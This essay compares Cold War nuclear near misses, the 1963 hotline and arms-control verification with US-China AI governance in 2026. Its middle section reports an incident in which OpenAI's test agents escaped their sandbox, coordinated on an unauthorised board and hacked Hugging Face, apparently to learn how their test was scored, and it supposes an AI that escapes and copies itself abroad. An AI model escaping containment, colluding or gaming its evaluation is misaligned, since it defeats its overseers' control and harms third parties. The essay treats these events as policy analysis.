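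*Too Close for Comfort* is also generous in what it counts as a near miss. It includes the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which Israel's defence minister reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Her refusal is an example of civilian control working as intended.

Any public list of close calls is incomplete because governments keep many of the records secret. The true number is presumably higher than the known one, as the political scientist Andrew Bennett points out. Lewis and colleagues found little about China or North Korea, and warn readers not to take this as a sign that nothing happened there.

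Crediting safeguards for the absence of nuclear war also carries a practical risk, even if they did prevent war in most of these cases. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A leader who believes that the safeguards always hold will be more willing to risk a confrontation.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

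If the yearly risk of nuclear use in war was a constant *p* after August 1945, and each year was independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use in war | Chance of an 81-year record without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The long run of years without nuclear use makes a yearly risk of 10 percent almost impossible to believe. By the usual statistical convention, it also rules out anything above about 3.6 percent, because at that level a run this long would have had only a 5 percent chance. It is much weaker evidence about risks below that. Such a run is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Over a century, the difference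 between them is large, since a yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives a 10 percent chance of nuclear use and a yearly risk of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* trials. With no nuclear use in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. The rule treats every possible risk from zero to one as equally likely before any evidence, which is a strange assumption about nuclear war. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 0.6 percent. Because the choice of starting point can halve the estimate, the data do little to determine it.

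Laplace's rule also helps to judge whether a near miss is evidence of danger or of safety. If there were *n* near misses in the 81 years, each with the same unknown chance of ending in nuclear use, the rule puts that chance at 1/(*n* + 2), because none did. Near misses came at a rate of *n*/81 a year, so the yearly risk is *n*/81 × 1/(*n* + 2). This is 1.1 percent for the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*, and would be 1.2 percent for 100 cases.

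On these assumptions, the number of near misses makes almost no difference to the estimate. Each additional one is another opportunity for disaster but also more evidence that something prevents disasters, and the two effects nearly cancel. A longer list therefore does little to support pessimists, or optimists who point out that every incident on it ended well. The estimate should depend on the details of the incidents. It is mildly reassuring when independent radars contradict an alarm before the president is on the line, but not when a captain orders the torpedo prepared and can't get down the stairs.

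The risk of nuclear war has clearly varied over time. October 1962 was far more dangerous than October 1996, and until 1949 only one country had the bomb. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was one in three in 1962 and 0.2 percent in each of the other 80 years. The chance of no nuclear use over the whole period would then be 57 percent, which is higher than under a constant annual risk of 1 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with one extremely dangerous year and fairly safe years before and after it.

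The years are not independent either. A faulty warning system or a reckless doctrine can last a decade, while a frightening crisis can make later years safer, as the Cuban crisis may have done by prompting the first superpower agreements. If one year's risk carries over into the next, the 81 years count as fewer than 81 independent trials, and the record is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The record also reflects average past conditions, whereas the risk in 2027 will depend on that year's arsenals, leaders and warning systems.

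The period without nuclear war is too short to show that the risk was as low as people normally demand of dangerous technology. According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1955 US Army report suggested that the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident inside the United States was 1 in 100,000 a year. Demonstrating a risk that low from the record alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 300,000 years without an accident.

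### Wars that leave nobody to count them

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be examined. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anybody looking back would find a history without one whether the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so the record would provide no information about the risk.

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If B-59 had fired its torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, billions of people would have survived. Even a large exchange between the superpowers would probably have left survivors in the southern hemisphere. Since people could have lived through a nuclear war, the fact that none has happened is still some evidence that the risk was low.

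People can observe a history without nuclear war only if someone survives to observe it, but a rough calculation suggests that correcting for this makes little difference. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and one such war in ten would leave no observers. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is then 44 percent, and the chance that anyone is left to observe the outcome is 92 percent. If there are observers, the chance that they see no nuclear war is therefore 0.44 divided by 0.92, or 48 percent. The correction would be large only if most nuclear wars would kill everybody. The evidence about nuclear risk is weak mainly because 81 years is a short time.

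### How many people stand in the way

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence. This matters most for the strong claim that race risk is an ordinary governance problem, because avoiding war is nearly as likely at a level of risk few people would accept as at one they might accept. Anyone who thinks Cold War management was adequate has to argue from how the safeguards worked, as Tertrais does.

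Those safeguards depended heavily on the series of people who had to act before a nuclear launch, and AI may have no equivalent. Before a false alarm in Colorado could lead to a launch, a duty officer, then senior commanders, then a president had to believe it, and then the crews had to turn their keys. Each of them had at least a few minutes and a strong personal reason to hope that the warning was wrong. A single company can decide to release a dangerous AI system, and a system that acts on its own, as several did in the incidents of 2026, may do its damage before anyone knows there is a decision to make.

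Rivals can also remove human checks deliberately. In the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a retaliatory strike semi-automatically. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could set off rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles. The Soviet Union had removed most of the people from the launch process because it feared being too slow, the same fear that drives an arms race.

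Leaving a person in place is not enough either. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines because of a number on a screen, although the sensors behind it showed nothing, and they did so again three days later. An operator judging an AI system's output may have even less to check it against. The 1979 alarm suggests that a better safeguard is a second source of information that does not pass through the same computer.

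Many AI failures will be small enough to survive and study, so companies and governments could learn the true failure rate from thousands of cases, whereas the generals had to guess it from a dozen nuclear near misses. But a long run of small failures is weak evidence about the risk of a rare large one, and a developer that is afraid of falling behind has a reason to hide its failures.

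## Crises as a route to agreement: 1962 to 1963 and 2026

A near miss can make the world safer if it scares governments into an agreement. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis, which ended on 28 October 1962. By the following August, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the hotline agreement and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. If fear produces restraint, a serious AI accident might lead the United States and China to similar agreements.

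### What the negotiators already had

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, and Time's *Test Ban Chronology* counts 353 meetings before the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962. In 1960, the United States had suggested banning atmospheric tests first, and it tried again with Britain in September 1961. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, replied that it would accept only a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

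Even the text of the treaty predates the crisis. In August 1962 the United States and Britain drafted a partial ban as an alternative to a full one. Soviet negotiators accepted this draft in July 1963 except for two clauses, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account based on the official documents. The Americans gave up the clause permitting peaceful explosions but kept the one on how a country could withdraw.

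The hotline has a similar history. Drafts had existed since 1954, and the crisis gave the final push, according to PNND, an international network of legislators working for nuclear disarmament.

### What the crisis changed

Kennedy and Khrushchev were already writing to each other about arms control as the crisis ended. Kennedy hoped they could make real progress "as we step back from danger." In December Khrushchev agreed to allow some inspections, but by July he was again refusing all of them.

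The best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped the test ban is that Moscow rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in 1960 and 1961, then accepted one in 1963. But other things had also changed. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year, and the American series in the Pacific finished on 3 November, six days after the crisis ended. A government with a year of new test results gives up less by stopping. The public was frightened of fallout. The Soviet quarrel with China had also become public by the summer of 1963, which gave Khrushchev another reason to reach an agreement with the West. The crisis probably hastened the treaty, but it is hard to show that the treaty would not have happened without it.

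The case for the hotline is stronger. The crisis had exposed a specific fault in communication between the two leaders, whose messages took hours to arrive. The new line cut this to minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, and neither side had to give up any weapons.

Harder proposals failed. On the first day of the Moscow talks, Khrushchev refused inspections, which ended hopes for a full test ban. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, wanted a non-aggression pact but had to drop the proposal. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, raised the spread of nuclear weapons, but neither Khrushchev nor Gromyko was interested. In August 1963, the month of the signing, the American government began preparing underground tests with higher yields.

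So the fear caused by the crisis helped to finish two agreements that diplomats had largely worked out beforehand. It did not lead Moscow to admit inspectors or either government to stop designing weapons.

### The hotline and its successors

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter circuit, not a red telephone. It linked the Pentagon and the Kremlin by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The two governments chose text to give leaders time to read and think before answering, and because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other.

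The hotline was first used in an international crisis in June 1967, when Israel was at war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Washington used it to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet so that Moscow would not take them for an intervention. The two sides used the line almost two dozen times during the six-day war. Simon and Simon (2017) argue in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that the Soviet Union used it much more broadly than the negotiators of 1963 had intended. Richard Nixon used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and the Reagan administration used it several more times. The Arms Control Association notes that there is no official public list of its uses, so outsiders can't tell how often it mattered.

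Later agreements added other channels, starting with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up risk reduction centres, which left the hotline free for heads of government. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election, according to an essay by Lonergan in War on the Rocks (2026). Unlike the 1967 message about the fleet, Obama's warning concerned something he believed Russia was doing on purpose, which better communication does little to stop.

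These channels are poor evidence that fear leads governments to show restraint. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement when tensions had eased in the early 1970s, and set up the risk reduction centres during the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did not lead to agreements comparable to those of 1963, although the two governments added a fax link to the hotline in 1984. Washington did not know about Stanislav Petrov's false alarm at the time, so it could not have frightened both governments into acting. Kennedy likewise did not know about the nuclear torpedo on B-59 when he agreed to the hotline, so it cannot have influenced his decision.

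### From Hugging Face to Shenzhen

In 2026, the US and China reached an agreement two months after an AI scare. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

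The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The diplomacy began before the breach. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May to open a government dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. The timing suggests that the breach contributed to this proposal, but does not prove it.

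Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that month. They also agreed that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. The announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

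On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, and that each could alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

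Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". The narrower version would allow an AI system to act alone in a minor operation, and neither version defines human involvement. The agreement still goes further than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons and took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

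Neither president offered to slow down. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI needed careful handling because a few things about it were bad. He rejected global regulation and anything else that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

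### Confidence-building without arms control

Lonergan argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not restrain AI development, change the balance of power, or provide for verification or enforcement. She thinks arms control for AI looks unpromising because cheating would be hard to detect and governments would not want to disclose what their systems can do. She also expects the great powers to hesitate to accept any limit because nobody knows how large the military advantage will be.

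She is more hopeful about confidence-building, though she thinks features specific to AI will limit it. The Cold War measures worked between enemies because both wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen. The same could be true of AI. She cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. She also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. If that description is fair, the incident was closer to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis than the Hugging Face breach was, and far fewer people noticed it.

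Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan finds some value even in this, because a government that departs from its usual practice gives its rivals an early warning. She adds that negotiators can treat the talks as the goal and lose sight of the military benefit.

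Other writers propose building on the same Cold War models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop accidents with AI-enabled systems from escalating. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. The Biden-Xi statement provides some support for this view.

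### Crises that close channels

Crises between Washington and Beijing have often interrupted talks, unlike the crisis of 1962, which led to agreement in 1963. The two governments have had a leaders' hotline since 1998, but Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China pulled back from talks after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues, along with talks on climate change. During the balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not answer the defence telephone link, which was meant for such emergencies.

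Biden and Xi reopened military talks in November 2023 and agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, according to Lawfare. This came nine months after the Chinese balloon incident, about as long as the test ban took after the Cuban missile crisis, so the scare may have helped. But the agreement mostly restored contacts that China had cut off the year before. The AI dialogue met in May 2024 and did not meet again for more than two years.

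One obstacle is Beijing's suspicion about the purpose of the talks. A social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that AI safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks China may see proposals to pause training the same way. He points out that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while behind, and he considers this the better parallel for AI. A crisis could easily make China more inclined to race than to negotiate.

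### What a hotline can fix

A hotline helps when one government believes something false about another, and the other knows the truth and can convince its rival of it. All three conditions held in 1967. The Soviet Union might have misread the American fleet's movements, but Washington knew what the fleet was doing, and Soviet observers could check the American explanation by watching the ships.

An AI-driven cyberattack that one country wrongly blames on the other's government meets the first condition. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers and might well have assumed that Washington had ordered it. A quick explanation could have prevented retaliation.

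The second condition would have failed for a week, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible. An American official who answered the line on 14 July could truthfully have said only that the government had not ordered an attack. Even after a company knows, it may not tell the government. No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. China's government has much more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job of overseeing them, and some lack the technical staff to do it.

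The third condition may be the hardest to meet, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say its AI did it by accident. Technical logs could support the claim, but they might reveal how the system works and what it can do. A record of honest alerts about minor incidents would help, which is a good reason to start using the channel before a serious one occurs.

A hotline would be more useful if an AI system escaped and copied itself onto computers in several countries. The country it came from could tell others what to look for, and the governments at both ends of the hotline would want to stop it. The warning would still be embarrassing to send, and it would help only if the sender had noticed the escape in time.

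A hotline does almost nothing to stop both sides from building too fast, because Washington is right that China is trying to catch up, and China is right that the United States is trying to stay ahead. The Korea Times column makes the best case for a modest effect, arguing that suspicion would be a weaker excuse for recklessness if each government could see the other's fears and precautions. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, so an American could easily assume that the other five do no testing. A dialogue could correct that assumption if it is wrong. But the column also argues that the fiercest pressure on Silicon Valley companies comes from each other, and talks with Beijing would not reduce it.

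### Would an AI accident have the same effect?

Kennedy announced the Cuban crisis on television, and for six days people around the world could follow it and imagine how it might end. AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to show what a near miss could have become, so people who agree on every detail of the Hugging Face breach can still disagree about what nearly happened. Some may see it as a warning of systems that nobody can control, while others may see a badly isolated test that did little damage. Much of the evidence is also in a company's logs, and the public learns of it when the company or its chosen investigators publish a report.

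The Cuban crisis also made both governments fear the same war. The Hugging Face incident was an American problem involving an American company's agents, and Chinese officials could reasonably have taken it as a sign that their rival was careless. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. As long as each side sees the other's systems as the danger, an accident gives it a reason to go faster. An accident that harmed both countries, or that either could just as easily have caused, would be more like the Cuban crisis.

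The superpowers survived the Cuban missile crisis almost unharmed and could act on what they had learned. To have a similar effect, an AI accident would have to be large enough to make two governments act and small enough to leave them able to respond. Such an accident is possible. An AI system that shut down hospitals in several countries for a week might qualify. But nobody controls the size of the first big accident, and if advanced AI can do irreversible harm, a plan that waits for a crisis risks the irreversible accident happening first.

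If an AI crisis did frighten governments into seeking agreement, the months after the Cuban missile crisis suggest that they would turn to proposals already drafted. In late 2026, those proposals cover incident alerts, shared testing methods and promises about human control. Plans for pacing development are at a much earlier stage, and the Center for American Progress doubts that key groups will take them up unless the US or Chinese government first treats pacing as at least a possibility.

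## Whether AI development can be seen and counted as missiles were

Unlike a hotline, a limit on AI development would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Without it, a government that slowed down while its rival secretly carried on could lose a great deal. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem. In 1972 they settled for limits on what satellites could photograph, and they took another 15 years to agree on inspectors.

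### How the superpowers counted missiles

SALT I and the ABM Treaty relied entirely on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large and do not move, and count missile submarines in the shipyard or in port. Radars tracked test flights. Arms treaties also barred each side from interfering with this surveillance, for example by jamming satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets.

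The treaties mostly counted launchers because nobody could see the warheads. A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten, and a warhead in storage fits in an ordinary building. Because SALT I counted the visible launchers and not the warheads they carried, it left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

From the INF Treaty onwards, the two sides also exchanged data on the number, type and location of their missiles. Listing the missiles at each base makes a lie easier to expose. A visit to one Russian base can show that its figure is false, whereas the United States would have to know about most Russian bases to disprove a national total. Under New START, the two countries sent each other more than 25,000 notifications, for instance to report that a missile had moved.

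Inspectors then checked the declarations. They carried out roughly 850 inspections under the INF Treaty, mostly by counting missiles and measuring them with simple tools. The INF Treaty, START I and New START each capped routine visits, at between 10 and 28 a year. Under New START, inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile. The host opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design.

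At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 inspectors lived outside the gates and examined, by X-ray if necessary, anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. They could not go inside. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Americans did this outside a Russian factory for two decades, while Russians did the same in Utah, and takes this as evidence that verification can sustain a treaty without trust. But New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

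Governments report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much uranium and plutonium each civilian nuclear plant holds. Inspectors check these reports by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material, which the agency puts at 8 kg for plutonium, before anyone could make it into a weapon. This typically means a visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

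Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system in each field: the IAEA's newer agreements, the inspections under INF and the two START treaties, and the network that listens for nuclear tests. But few governments have seriously tried to cheat these systems, so the systems are not thoroughly tested. The most prominent case of cheating is Russia's missile banned under the INF Treaty, a violation the United States made public 26 years after the treaty took effect.

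Nuclear inspectors have had much more trouble finding hidden plants than counting declared ones. The IAEA's older agreements failed repeatedly because they covered only the plants that governments had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and other countries learned how close it had come to a bomb only after defeating it in the Gulf War of 1991. Dozens of countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location, but the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

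*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) slightly overstates the importance of verification when it says that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification of its own. American intelligence said it could not confidently check Russian compliance after START I expired, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain. Verification matters most when a government would gain by cheating, which is what people fear in an AI race.

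### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They needed inspections because an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists then could not always tell the two apart. An inspector could visit the site and look for evidence of an explosion, but he could also look around on the way.

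To illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections, suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and inspectors chose which to visit at random and always recognised a test when they reached it. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were tests, three inspections would have a 50 percent chance of finding at least one and seven would have an 81 percent chance. Either number of inspections might well deter a large programme, though neither would reliably catch a single test.

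So no seismologist could have said that seven was enough and three was not. Daley calls each number a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Opponents of a full ban also had a real technical worry, cavity decoupling, in which a bomb that explodes inside a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. They assumed that the Soviet Union could dig such cavities easily and secretly, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what Moscow would risk if caught.

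The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside its rival's territory. The negotiators therefore did not have to settle the argument over the number of inspections.

Scientists eventually became much better at detecting nuclear tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Despite these improvements in detection, the treaty has not entered into force.

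### Why a state may refuse to be watched

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this problem in a 2020 study of why arms control is so rare. Any agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same access can also reveal targets and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow enough monitoring to satisfy the other. Two governments may therefore both want a limit and still fail to agree, because any monitoring sufficient to reveal cheating would also expose too much.

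Silos easily met the condition in 1972, because both countries already had satellites that could count them. Mobile missiles were harder, because they survive an attack only if the enemy doesn't know where they are. START I therefore let either country suspend almost all inspections in a crisis while it dispersed its forces. Soft covers on warheads were a simple way to relax the constraint, since they let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.

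Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo has one use and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be in a factory that has legitimate trade secrets. An inspector would have to see far more to be sure what the fermenter was used for, and the owner would have more to lose by letting the inspector in.

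The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

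The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the convention. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Without inspections, the American government could prove neither that it had kept its promise nor that Moscow had broken its own. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system and failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. An unverified ban on some kind of AI research could easily have the same result, restraining the governments that meant to comply but leaving them unable to reassure anyone.

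### What AI development leaves to see

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, which are hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC has no rival of similar scale in the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. An agreement could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. At present, a factory for frontier chips would be too big and complex to build in secret.

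Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located data centres housing only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into, but someone could be hiding some of them.

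Once someone has installed the chips, they give themselves away mainly through heat. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what satellites can find, with sizes in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The top of the power range for the largest site comes from Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

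| Size of site | Power | What is visible from above | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | A very large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for so small a building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

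The limit of about 10 MW comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the table assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

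Electricity records would be of limited help in detecting AI development. A utility can easily notice a 10 MW load that runs day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power in the same way. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, some using up to 500 MW.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a data centre could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 H100s, and satellites would probably not detect the heat. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part. Laying the cables would also require specialised ships, and there are only about 60 in the world. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would be more likely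 to use an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

Other parts of AI development leave almost nothing to find. A better training algorithm is an idea that can spread in a conversation. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Counting chips under an agreement would not reveal that somebody had copied the file, although a government would need many chips to run the model on a large scale.

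Outside observers also can't see what a computation is for. A single data centre can serve a chatbot, design a drug, analyse intelligence and train a banned model in the same week. Daley places AI development between the missile silo and the fermenter, because a large training cluster is easy to see but it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think-tank, argues that applying arms control to AI is a category error. Arms control counts and caps weapons, it says, whereas AI is a general capability for which countries compete through chips, factories, talent and energy, and arms control was never designed for such a competition. That is true of SALT but less true of the IAEA, which has spent decades counting the inputs to a civilian industry. NIPP's argument is stronger on motives, since a government that sees compute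 as the basis of its economy has more reason to resist a cap on it than on a class of missile.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker's study appears to be the first to examine in detail what nuclear verification implies for AI. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, along with mechanisms built into those chips, such as a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity. He concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

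He reaches this conclusion by listing the main objections governments raised to nuclear inspections and looking for the nearest precedent for each. AI companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly every country has disclosed its civilian nuclear plants, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Inspections would cost money, but by his rough calculation they would cost about as much as the IAEA's or less, and the agency had about $150 million for verification in 2022. Governments might lack the legal authority to let inspectors in, but they have started with small inspection systems before. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

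Baker's conclusion depends on demanding conditions, and he calls the preparations "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips that protect the owner's secrets, resist tampering and have an acceptable cost. Governments would have to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend quickly if they became more worried. It must also not be possible to get round the rules with ordinary consumer chips.

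A weakness of the argument is that he matches the difficulties one at a time to different nuclear systems. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into missile bases, but the inspectors visited only declared sites, and both countries relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. The IAEA does investigate secret sites and examines civilian plants in detail, but mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, which had less power to refuse. An agreement between the United States and China would need IAEA-style access between two equals, which no nuclear treaty has achieved. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon similarly complain that people who borrow from nuclear history often move freely between the IAEA's work inside countries and arms control between them.

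### Checks inside the data centre

Work since 2023 has mostly concerned Baker's technical condition. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, he and others describe six largely separate ways to check large-scale AI work:

- security features in the chips themselves, which would record what the chips had done
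- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that measure how hard the chips are working
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

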